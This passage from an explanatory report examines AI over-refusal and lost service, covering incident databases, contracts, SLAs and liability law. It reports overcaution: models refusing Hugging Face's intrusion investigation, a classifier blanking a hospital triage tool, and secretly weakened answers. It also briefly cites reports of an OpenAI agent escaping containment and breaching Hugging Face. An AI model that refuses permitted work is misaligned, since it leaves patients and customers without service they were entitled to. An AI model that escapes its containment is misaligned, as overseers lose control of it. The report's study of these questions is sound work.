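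Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most of the crossings may have gone well, but that's hard to judge without knowing how many cars got stuck and how long each one waited. The company also said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to give the cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively, and to improve its work with emergency services.

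This was wrongful unavailability, much like a classifier's false positive, because a safeguard that was too cautious for the conditions stopped a car that could have crossed safely. Waymo's remedy involves the same trade-off, since a car that requests help less often will block fewer junctions but may sometimes go when it should have waited.

### Why regulators count stopped cars

The main federal reporting rule for driverless cars, which dates from 2021, covers crashes, so a car that delays an ambulance without hitting anything doesn't have to be reported under it. But in November 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, revised the data it collects to cover stoppages. In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed collecting data on immobilized vehicles as well as crashes.

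A separate California law, AB 1777, took effect in July 2026. It lets police send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars appears to break a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must start directing them away within two minutes. Such an order is more useful to a fire crew than a report because it can clear the cars from the street while the fire is still burning.

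Regulators probably paid attention to robotaxi stoppages mainly because other people saw and suffered from them. A driver stuck behind a robotaxi can film it, and a fire crew can record the time and place, so the company can't easily dispute that the car was there. When a chatbot wrongly refuses to answer a question, often only the user knows.

Driverless-car companies need state permits to operate on public roads, so California already had regulators who could ask them for more data. No agency issues a similar permit for general-purpose chatbots in California.

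A stopped car is also easier to count than a mistaken refusal. A regulator can record where the car stopped and for how long before anyone decides whether the software worked as intended. Safeguards that make planned mistakes are a problem for both the electricity standard and the EU's AI Act, and a simple count of stoppages avoids that problem. The equivalent for AI would be a count of all blocks, which would include many correct refusals, just as the count of stopped cars includes some justified stops.

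The comparison works best when an AI refusal also harms someone other than the user. The patient in the triage example didn't choose the model and couldn't switch to another, much like someone waiting for an ambulance that is stuck behind a stalled car.

### Other countries

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires reports of serious incidents. It defines them mainly by the damage they cause or threaten, so an interruption would normally count only if it put something else at risk. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore seems slightly too sweeping in stating that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reporting.

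South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for handling safety incidents and to send the government the results of their risk management. The report covers the company's precautions rather than each incident, and loss of service isn't a separate reason to report. Japan's 2025 AI law relies mostly on voluntary cooperation and has no general duty to report incidents.

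China comes closest to treating availability as part of AI safety. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to offer a stable and continuous service. Providers must also report any illegal content they find to the authorities, but these rules don't require them to report interruptions in service. Under separate rules on network incidents, in force since November 2025, operators must report large disruptions of important systems, whether or not AI is involved.

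China has also set a numerical limit on over-refusal. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from its national cybersecurity standards committee, tells providers to test models on questions they should answer as well as questions they should refuse. A model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, or 15 in a sample of 300. Many of these questions concern Chinese politics, history and culture, presumably because a censored model could otherwise pass by avoiding those subjects. The limit applies only to the test, not to refusals of real users' questions.

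## Incident databases: what gets recorded as harm

Most AI incidents fall outside the reporting laws, so the public record of them comes mainly from databases that researchers and international bodies compile from news stories. These databases generally define harm more broadly than the laws do, and none of the main ones excludes harm from losing a service. But a wrongful block is usually recorded only if it causes visible damage and a journalist reports it.

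### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers. Members of the public submit reports, and editors decide which ones describe an incident. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A group of 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. Most of them submit articles they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what a small group of people reads.

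The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and picks out those that involve AI. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the monitor uses the most common label. About 1,000 events a day enter this process, and the OECD gives two different averages, 10 and 30, for the number that remain. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

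AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also covers automated systems that don't use AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from the AIID and classifies them, so a case that the AIID leaves out presumably won't appear there either. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions and categories that these projects use:

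| Collection | What it includes | Source of cases | How it sorts harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Several optional schemes |
| AIM | Events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, or plausibly could | News articles | Health; critical infrastructure; rights; property, communities or the environment |
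| AIAAIC | Sudden public events that take the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and cause or could cause harm | News articles and public submissions | Separate fields for external harms and consequences |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AIID | The AIID | Cause, severity and seven domains of risk |

Of these definitions, only AIAAIC's mentions disruption or loss in general terms. The June suspension of Fable 5 was sudden, public and disruptive, so it might fit that definition better than the others.

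### Where a lost service could count

The OECD's definition of an incident includes "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure". The EU's AI Act has similar wording but requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible. If an AI system had caused the 14-hour Optus outage, the failed emergency calls would probably have met the OECD's definition even if nobody had died.

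The OECD's definition covers the "use" of an AI system as well as its malfunction. Under the AI Act, a provider that blocks some harmless requests on purpose can argue that nothing malfunctioned. That argument fails under the OECD's definition, because a classifier that works as planned is still an AI system in use. The block must still lead to one of the listed harms, which don't include a few hours of lost time. If a triage tool returned no answer for a poisoned patient and a nurse noticed in time, the event could count as a hazard.

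In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, which is based on the same definition and lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework covers incidents that involve several interacting AI systems and distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors. Both features would help describe the triage example, in which one company's classifier blocked another company's tool.

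The AIID has the most specific rules on lost service. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that an outage "is not ordinarily an AI incident", however many users it affects. It becomes one if it has a documented consequence, such as interrupted emergency care, loss of critical access or a material financial loss. By contrast, the American telephone rule counts user-minutes and doesn't require anyone to show harm. Anthropic's outage on 13 November probably wouldn't qualify for the AIID unless one of the scheduled tasks that never ran turned out to be important.

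Atherton and McGregor take the same approach to individual users. A product's failure to answer isn't an incident by itself, but an AI system's omission can cause one if real harm follows. An unjustified account suspension may also qualify, but only if an AI system helped cause the harm, so a classifier's mistaken ban could count while a human moderator's probably couldn't.

The editors normally record cases where a driverless car gets in the way of an emergency crew or a system wrongly turns down job applicants. They need more evidence of harm when someone was denied the AI service itself. This seems reasonable as a general rule, because most refusals do the user very little harm.

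By default, the guide excludes failures that occur only in testing, such as Fable 5's refusal of nearly all the rare-disease cases in one study. Unfortunately, this keeps most of the best evidence on over-refusal out of the incident count. A study like that might qualify as an "issue", the AIID's term for a risk or recurring concern not yet tied to a specific harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) that a backlog of such reports had built up by then.

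### Categories and forms

Once a case is in a database, somebody has to decide what kind of harm it involved. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, though none covers every incident. One comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, whose *Adding structure to AI Harm* lists common categories such as harm to health, financial loss, property damage and violations of rights, and allows users to add more. An editor could add "denied access", but incidents that other people had already coded wouldn't have the label.

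The AIID editors' list of preferred tags includes privacy and information integrity, which roughly match two of the three classic aims of information security, but omits the third, availability. Atherton and McGregor expect the vocabulary to keep changing, so they could easily add an availability tag.

The sample report form from Sidhu and colleagues has a similar gap. Its options for harm are physical, psychological, financial, environmental and reputational harm, discrimination, privacy violation, and "other". Denied access would have to go under "other" unless it led to one of the listed harms. The list of suspected causes doesn't mention safeguards, although there is a separate box for describing them. The form also has a field for the date when the system returned to normal functioning, which suits an outage but not a classifier whose normal functioning has been too strict since launch.

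Other parts of the form are better suited to recording lost service. The incident description begins with what the system "did or failed to do", and the accompanying guidelines suggest recording how long a service was disrupted. The guidelines also recommend counting false positives, but these are false alarms in a company's incident monitoring. The concern is that too many alerts will overwhelm the staff who review them, not that users will lose service.

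### The entries on Hugging Face

A web search on 6 December 2026 for "incidentdatabase.ai incident Hugging Face intrusion AI agent July 2026" found two entries in the OECD's monitor. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, treats the break-in as direct harm to property and organizational assets. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, identifies OpenAI as the agent's developer. Neither summary mentions that commercial models refused to help investigate the intrusion.

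Axios had already reported the refusals on 20 July, in an article mainly about the break-in. The monitor's method may explain why the refusals are missing from its summaries. It groups articles by event, and a language model writes each summary from three of those articles. A refusal mentioned partway through a story about a hack is easy to leave out and unlikely to get its own entry.

The monitor's method may also explain the duplicate entry. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so later ones can become a separate event. These two entries are five days apart. Anyone relying on the titles and summaries would count one break-in twice and miss the refusals.

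The search found no AIID entry, but a single web search can easily miss one. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to check the incident list, related organizations and alternative names before concluding that a case is missing. The search also covered only Hugging Face, so it doesn't show whether the databases include the June suspension, wrongful account bans or major chatbot outages.

The AIID's rules give some idea of how its editors might judge the refusals. There was a specific event involving AI models, and Hugging Face says their safeguards blocked the work. The company hasn't shown, though, that the delay caused any harm. The case might still count as near harm, which requires a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the AI system that prevented it. The switch to GLM-5.2 could be that outside factor. But the attack ended around the time Hugging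 Face detected it, so an editor could reasonably decide that the danger from the delay was too speculative.

### Cutting off access as a response

Databases also contain information about what people did after an incident, and loss of service is a common remedy. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the reported responses to incidents in the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They had a language model read one news article for each of 9,705 entries and pick out the responses. It found some in about 71% of the entries and labelled nearly all of these using 32 subcategories.

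Two subcategories cover restrictions. One is for disabling or limiting a system or feature, and the other is for limiting where or how people can use it. Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the labelled entries had at least one of these labels.

In 2023, after a data breach, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring. Popchanovska and colleagues code the order as a regulatory mandate and the block as an access limitation, and place both under "constructive risk controls". None of their 32 subcategories covers the harm the block caused Italians who had been using ChatGPT at work.

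The June suspension would fit the scheme equally well. Export controls count as a regulatory mandate, taking a model offline as a system restriction, and restoring it as recovery. A coder could label every step without recording what customers lost.

The taxonomy is meant to classify responses, and Popchanovska and colleagues are clear that it doesn't show whether a response did any good. Harm from a restriction belongs in an incident record's description of harm, but that description normally covers what the AI system originally did. Atherton and McGregor classify the suspension of a system as "containment", and editors attach such responses to the original incident instead of opening a new one.

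An editor could presumably create a separate record if a restriction injured somebody and an AI system had helped cause the injury. A shutdown that officials ordered and a company carried out would probably not qualify, because an AI system would not have helped cause the injury. In June there may also have been no original incident to attach the shutdown to, because the AIID generally treats a security weakness as an issue until somebody exploits it.

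The percentages for restrictions are only approximate. Two people checked 300 of the entries and agreed on 66% of the labels that either of them chose. Like the model, they saw only the subcategories' names, not their definitions. The model also made some clear mistakes. It labelled an incident involving ChatGPT as having led to a restriction when the article was describing Apple's suspension of a different product, and it missed the suspension of AI-written articles at the news site CNET. But even if the true share were half as large, somebody restricted an AI system in hundreds of entries.

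### Why refusals seldom reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognize AI's part in it, and a record has to survive. Then somebody has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fall within the database's scope.

The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose a dramatic accident has a 90% chance of passing each one, and a harmful refusal has a 30% chance. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 10,000 cases of each kind, the database would contain about 5,300 accidents and seven refusals.

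Refusals seem unlikely to be reported. A user may not notice that a weaker model has answered, and a hospital that gets a blank response may assume its own software is broken. The provider may delete its record within weeks. A company whose investigators were locked out during a break-in may prefer not to publicize the break-in. Hugging Face was unusual because it chose to publish and had a famous attack to write about.

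Automatic monitoring only partly makes up for this. Sidhu and colleagues cite the earlier study of Microsoft's AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The share is probably higher for refusals, since a monitor can easily record them as successful answers.

Mengesha and colleagues show how little a database can capture. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, they found three individual cases from 2025 in the OECD's monitor and counted them as four harms. Based largely on figures from OpenAI, they estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place that year. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the monitor mostly picked up cases that ended in death or injury,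 and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Even so, the number of entries did not show how often chatbots responded badly.

A rising count can mislead as well. In the same example, the estimated number of bad conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, but the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, so a smaller share of them went badly. Reports of wrongful blocks might likewise increase only because more people are using AI, or because journalists became interested in refusals after the Hugging Face case.

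For harms that are too scattered or private to make the news, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from providers. They also suggest starting with a precise question, such as how many times a month a safeguard wrongly blocks hospitals' requests to a model. Researchers can't calculate that from an incident database, but a provider could estimate it from a sample of its logs.

Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records doesn't show that a sector has no incidents. A low count is still some evidence that the worst cases are rare. If someone died after a popular chatbot plainly refused to help, the family could probably find the conversation, and journalists would want to report it. If such deaths were common, several would probably be well known by now. A low count is much weaker evidence about a classifier built into a hospital's software, because the patient's family might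 never learn that an AI system was involved.

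## Liability for wrongly withheld service

A company that loses money because an AI provider wrongly cut off its service will look first at its contract, in which the provider probably promised very little. Negligence law is not much more helpful, because courts have long been reluctant to make even regulated utilities pay when service fails.

### What the contracts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that use its API, offer the service "as available", with no promise that it will run without interruption. Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that someone is attacking the service, that the customer has broken the rules, or that the law forbids providing the service. It may also suspend access if providing the service would become materially more expensive. It must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer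 and restore access, but it accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes. The June suspension of Fable 5 falls within these terms.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement is somewhat more favorable to customers. If OpenAI suspends service because of a security emergency, it must make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. It also promises that the service will broadly match its documentation. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, who then has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. A much stricter classifier might count as such an update, but the right to leave doesn't compensate the customer for losses it has already suffered.

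Consumers get less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) expressly disclaim any warranty of availability. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let users appeal against a mistaken suspension but don't offer to compensate them for it. Those terms don't apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain.

| Terms | Uptime promise | Grounds for suspension | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|
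| Anthropic, business | None | Reasonable belief in an attack, a breach of the rules, a legal bar or a material rise in costs; loss of a needed supplier | Fees from the past 12 months |
| OpenAI, business | None in the general agreement | Legal requirement, breach or security emergency | Payments from the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Anthropic, consumer | None | Any reason, without notice | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
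| OpenAI, consumer | None | Breach, legal requirement, or use that could cause risk or harm | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |

Somebody who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. For a business, the losses a contract excludes probably matter more than the cap. Suppose a company paid Anthropic $600,000 over the past year, and a wrongful suspension costs it $200,000 in lost profit and $30,000 for a substitute model. The total is well below the cap, but Anthropic's terms exclude both items. OpenAI's agreement excludes lost profits but doesn't mention the cost of a substitute, so an OpenAI customer with the same losses might recover the $30,000 if it could show that OpenAI had broken the agreement. *OpenAI Business Terms*, archived by ConductAtlas, shows that OpenAI still excluded indirect damages in August 2026.

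Courts don't enforce every clause that limits liability. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, generally doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for deliberate wrongs, but a classifier error isn't deliberate in that sense. Both companies also send most disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions, so a thousand customers who each lost $100 can't easily sue together, and courts have few chances to set precedents.

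Companies sometimes correct their mistakes without a lawsuit. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI posted that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and that it was dealing with the effects on subscriptions and credits. The incident lasted about 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI didn't explain the cause, so it's unclear whether a safeguard was responsible.

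Consumers in the European Union have stronger rights than these contracts suggest. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a digital service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, including continuity. If it doesn't, they can ask the company to fix it and, if that fails, get a price reduction or end the contract. These remedies might help a subscriber whose chatbot refuses half of all ordinary questions, but the amount at stake would usually be part of a monthly fee.

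### Whether a refusal counts as downtime

Some business customers get a service-level agreement (SLA), in which the provider promises a certain level of uptime and usually a bill credit if it falls short. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers Amazon's service for running models from Anthropic and other companies, is a detailed example.

AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals. For each one it calculates the share of the customer's requests that did not return a 500 error, the web's code for a server failure. An interval with no requests counts as fully available. Monthly uptime is the average of all the intervals, and the credit depends on how low it falls:

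| Monthly uptime | Credit | Downtime in a 30-day month, if every request fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| 99.0% to just under 99.9% | 10% | More than 43 minutes, up to 7.2 hours |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | 25% | More than 7.2 hours, up to 36 hours |
| Below 95.0% | 100% | More than 36 hours |

A complete Bedrock outage of two and a half hours would reduce uptime to about 99.65%, and a customer with a $10,000 bill would get $1,000 off future bills. Suppose instead that a classifier wrongly blocks a fifth of the same customer's requests all month. On Anthropic's own API, a refusal returns an HTTP success code. If the same is true on Bedrock, uptime is 100% and the customer gets nothing. If the blocked requests had returned HTTP 500 errors, uptime would have been 80% and the customer would have received a credit for the whole month's charges.

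The AWS agreement doesn't mention refusals, so this is an inference from its definitions, though it seems fairly safe. Fallback would count as a success for the same reason. The agreement also excludes suspensions for breach of contract, and it excludes causes outside Amazon's reasonable control, which would probably cover a government order like the one in June. The credit is normally the customer's only remedy, and the customer must claim it and supply error logs.

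OpenAI charges extra for similar commitments. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime SLA for its current models, and the company offers the same uptime commitment to large customers who reserve capacity in advance. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, some enterprise agreements also give credits when the service misses its speed targets for certain models. The FAQ doesn't mention refusals, and a speed target wouldn't help a customer who quickly received the wrong response.

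Anthropic promises less, describing its standard API service as "best-effort availability" in *Service tiers*. It no longer sells a tier that aimed for 99.5% uptime, and existing commitments don't cover its newest models. Over the 90 days to late April 2026, Anthropic's API was available about 99.05% of the time, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), which called that substandard for business software. A month at that level would entitle customers to a 10% credit under AWS's scale.

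A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a different definition, one that counts wrongly refusing an agreed type of request as a failure. The two sides would then need a way to decide which refusals were wrongful. A simpler version would set a maximum refusal rate on a fixed set of test questions that both sides had approved.

### Harming someone and failing to help

Contract terms don't bind a patient who never agreed to them. The patient could sue for negligence, but would first have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care. The law distinguishes between making someone worse off and failing to make them better off, and usually imposes no general duty to help.

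The New York case *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928) applied this distinction to a utility. The water company had a contract with the city of Rensselaer to supply its fire hydrants for $42.50 a year each. A fire spread from another building to Moch's warehouse and destroyed it. Moch claimed that the water company knew about the fire but didn't supply enough pressure to put it out.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the state's highest court, rejected the claim. The city had made the contract for its own benefit and had not given each resident a right to sue. The company hadn't started the fire, and its failure was at most "a refusal to become an instrument for good". A statute that required it to supply water didn't change the result. Cardozo also doubted that the company had meant to risk paying for a burned city in return for a small fee.

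Refusing a request resembles supplying too little water pressure to fight a fire, because the AI system fails to help with a harm, such as a poisoning or a break-in, that it didn't cause. But Cardozo accepted that someone who has begun a task can be liable for leaving part of it undone, as when a surgeon operates without sterilizing the instruments. An AI agent that changes half of a hospital's records and then refuses to continue might be in a similar position. A provider that secretly weakens an answer, as Anthropic initially did with questions about developing language models, might be too, because people may still rely on the answer.

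*Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985) is harder to defend. In July 1977 a failure in Con Edison's system blacked out most of New York City. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant in Queens, had no running water because his building's pump needed electricity. He went to the basement to get water and fell on the dark stairs. A grocery chain that was a Con Edison customer had already sued over the same blackout. The jury in that case found Con Edison grossly negligent, and the chain won damages for spoiled food and lost business.

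Strauss lost his claim against Con Edison. He paid the company for the electricity in his apartment, but the landlord paid for the electricity on the stairs. The court held that Con Edison owed him no duty on the stairs, because otherwise the company might have to pay almost anyone in a city of millions. The dissent objected that nobody had produced evidence that such claims would ruin the company. That objection seems strong, since the court based the limit on who paid the bill, which had very little to do with how badly Con Edison had behaved.

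The patient in the earlier example, whose triage tool returned a blank because a classifier mistook poisoning for a weapons question, is in much the same position as Strauss, because the hospital is the customer but the patient gets hurt. A court outside New York might be more generous, and fewer people can sue over one patient's death than over a citywide blackout. But the patient's family would have an easier claim against the hospital, which clearly owes its patients a duty of care. The hospital would then have to recover what it could from its suppliers under their contracts. OpenAI's business agreement requires a company that builds an application on its models to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over that application.

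### Money alone

Most people who lose access to an AI service lose time or money but aren't injured, and negligence law rarely compensates for purely financial loss.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), contractors negligently cut a power cable, which left a steel factory without electricity for 14 and a half hours. The factory had to empty a furnace before the metal solidified, which reduced the metal's value by £368 and cost £400 in profit on that batch. It could also have processed four more batches during the power cut, for a profit of £1,767. The Court of Appeal awarded the first two amounts because they followed from physical damage, but refused the third because it did not.

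California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2019, after a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of people from their homes. It held that local businesses couldn't recover the income they lost when their customers left. The court worried that liability would have no clear limit, because almost every loss of income causes a smaller loss for someone else. The concern also applies to AI to some extent, since one provider may serve millions of businesses. It is less convincing when a provider blocks one identifiable customer, but that customer has a contract with the provider, and courts generally leave such losses to the contract's terms.

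Under this approach, Hugging Face would recover little for a few lost hours. If the delay had let the intruder destroy equipment, the company could have claimed for physical damage, but it would still have had to overcome *Moch* and its contract.

### Why carriers pay so little

Telephone and telegraph companies have limited their liability for well over a century. In 1887 a Philadelphia wool dealer named Primrose sent a coded telegram in which "bay" meant that he had bought wool. Western Union delivered the word as "buy", and Primrose's agent bought more. Primrose claimed to have lost more than $20,000. The US Supreme Court let him recover only the $1.15 he had paid for the message, because the form he signed limited the company's liability unless the sender paid extra to have the message repeated back.

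In 1921 the court went further in *Western Union v. Esteve Brothers*, holding that once the company had filed its prices and conditions with the federal regulator, the liability limit was part of the price and bound customers whether or not they had agreed to it. Telephone companies later filed similar limits, often restricting a customer to a refund for the period without service. Courts mostly upheld these limits except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Carriers that no longer file such terms put them in contracts.

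These limits were part of a bargain in which the regulator kept prices low and made the carrier serve everyone on equal terms, and in return the carrier didn't have to cover every customer's losses from a missed call. AI providers have much the same liability caps, but without regulated prices or a duty to serve. They would have to defend the caps by arguing that customers can choose another supplier or pay more for a stronger guarantee, which is true only for some customers.

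### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The most important recent test of this liability began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for protecting customers' computers from attack. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows machines, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Falcon disabled the computers it was meant to protect, although this wasn't a false positive, because it hadn't mistaken a harmless program for an attack.

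Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October. Its claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and product defect, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. CrowdStrike filed its own suit, blaming Delta's negligence for the number of cancellations.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Ellerbe found this sufficient for a claim of gross negligence. She also allowed the trespass claim. Accounts differ on whether the fraud claim survived. KSL reported that a narrowed version did, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* listed fraud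 among the claims she dismissed.

Delta may still win little despite the ruling. At this stage, a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's view that Georgia's rule on financial losses greatly restricts what Delta can recover outside the contract, and that the judge acknowledged the contract's liability cap. The security executive Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management in 2024 that such caps could leave a customer with "a nominal victory in court" that cost more to win than it paid.

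In its annual report of March 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence, 20 months after the failure. It couldn't estimate what it might have to pay.

Other claimants have fared worse so far. A federal court dismissed a suit by delayed passengers in June 2025 because, as CrowdStrike explained, a law deregulating the airlines overrides state claims about airline services. The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026. That law is specific to air travel, so it wouldn't block a suit by a hospital patient. Insurance claims can also be disputed. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer is refusing to pay United Airlines, arguing that others have already compensated the airline in full.

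An AI customer would probably have a weaker case than Delta. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers that Delta owned, so Delta could claim trespass and describe the harm as something CrowdStrike did. When a hosted model refuses a question, the customer's machines keep working. The closest AI equivalent to Delta's allegation would be that a provider released a new classifier without testing it on ordinary traffic and blocked thousands of hospitals overnight.

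### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A contract can't take away an injured person's rights under the directive.

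It covers a narrow range of damage. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for lost or corrupted data they don't use professionally. They can't claim for purely financial loss, and companies can't claim as victims. So neither Hugging Face nor a programmer who missed a deadline would get compensation.

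An injured person's claim would depend mainly on whether the refusal made the product defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and the needs of the people it was meant for. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, such as a smoke alarm's failure to sound.

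The triage tool is a fairly good test case. Like a smoke alarm, it mainly exists to protect people, in this case by ensuring that urgent patients are seen in time. A patient is surely entitled to expect that it won't return a blank because the patient was poisoned. The legal test depends on what the public can expect, so it matters little whether the classifier worked as its designers intended. This avoids the AI Act's difficulty with planned mistakes.

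If the manufacturer warned hospitals that the tool sometimes gives no answer and told them to have a nurse ready, it could still argue that people should expect less of the tool and more of the hospital. The family would also have to show that an answer would have saved the patient. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as its logs, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the manufacturer built another company's model into the tool, that company might also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

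Liability is much harder to establish for a general chatbot. Someone with chest pain who gets a refusal and a suggestion to call an ambulance has arguably received the safest possible response. The directive also says that information isn't a product, so a company might argue that a missing answer is only missing information, not a product defect. That argument seems weaker for software that sorts patients than for a chatbot that discusses symptoms, but courts haven't had the chance to rule on it.

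A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants who still have to prove fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and either an AI system's output or its failure to produce one, which could have included a refusal. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national rules on fault continue to apply.

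### Legal protection for blocking

American law also protects some companies that block too much. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields an online service from liability for actions it takes in good faith to restrict "access to or availability of" material it considers objectionable. Congress wanted websites to be able to remove offensive posts without fear of lawsuits. A second part protects companies that give others tools to block such material.

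Security companies have relied on that second part to defend alleged false positives. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court protected an antivirus company whose product had blocked another company's software. The same court limited that protection in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), holding that it doesn't cover a company that labels a rival's program a threat to hurt that rival, so a company that makes an honest mistake faces much less legal risk.

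Whether section 230(c)(2) protects chatbot providers is unsettled. A hosted model plausibly counts as an "interactive computer service", because many people reach it through a shared server. The better-known part of section 230 covers only content that comes from somebody else, so it may not protect a company whose model writes the text. An appeals court has suggested that section 230(c)(2) can protect even a company that helped create what it blocked. But a refusal usually stops the model from writing something new, and a court might not regard that as restricting access to existing "material". The answer may matter little in suits by a provider's own customers, whose contract already rules out most claims, but it would matter more if a patient or another outsider sued.

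American telephone companies have a more conditional version of this protection. A company that follows the robocall rules described earlier, including the requirement to provide a contact point for disputed blocks, can avoid liability under federal communications law for calls it blocks by mistake. A similar arrangement would suit AI providers quite well, since it would place little burden on them when they were right to withhold service.

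The EU's Digital Services Act concentrates on remedies. A company that stores material for its users must give reasons when it removes their material or suspends their accounts for breaking the law or its rules, and must say whether it used automated tools. Larger online platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to automated tools. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. They can also seek compensation for losses caused by a company's breach of these duties.

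Chatbots also fit this law badly. A chatbot that keeps a user's past conversations may be storing material for that user, so its provider might have to give reasons for suspending the account. But the duty to hear complaints applies to platforms that spread users' material to the public, which excludes private conversations. It could apply to public pages where people share chats or custom chatbots. Even if a chatbot's web search counted as a search engine, these duties wouldn't follow, because they apply to storage services and platforms. An ordinary refusal also removes nothing that the user posted. Most likely, providers would have to explain account suspensions but could decide what notice, if any, to show when a classifier blocks a question.

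### Whether over-blocking is the cheaper mistake

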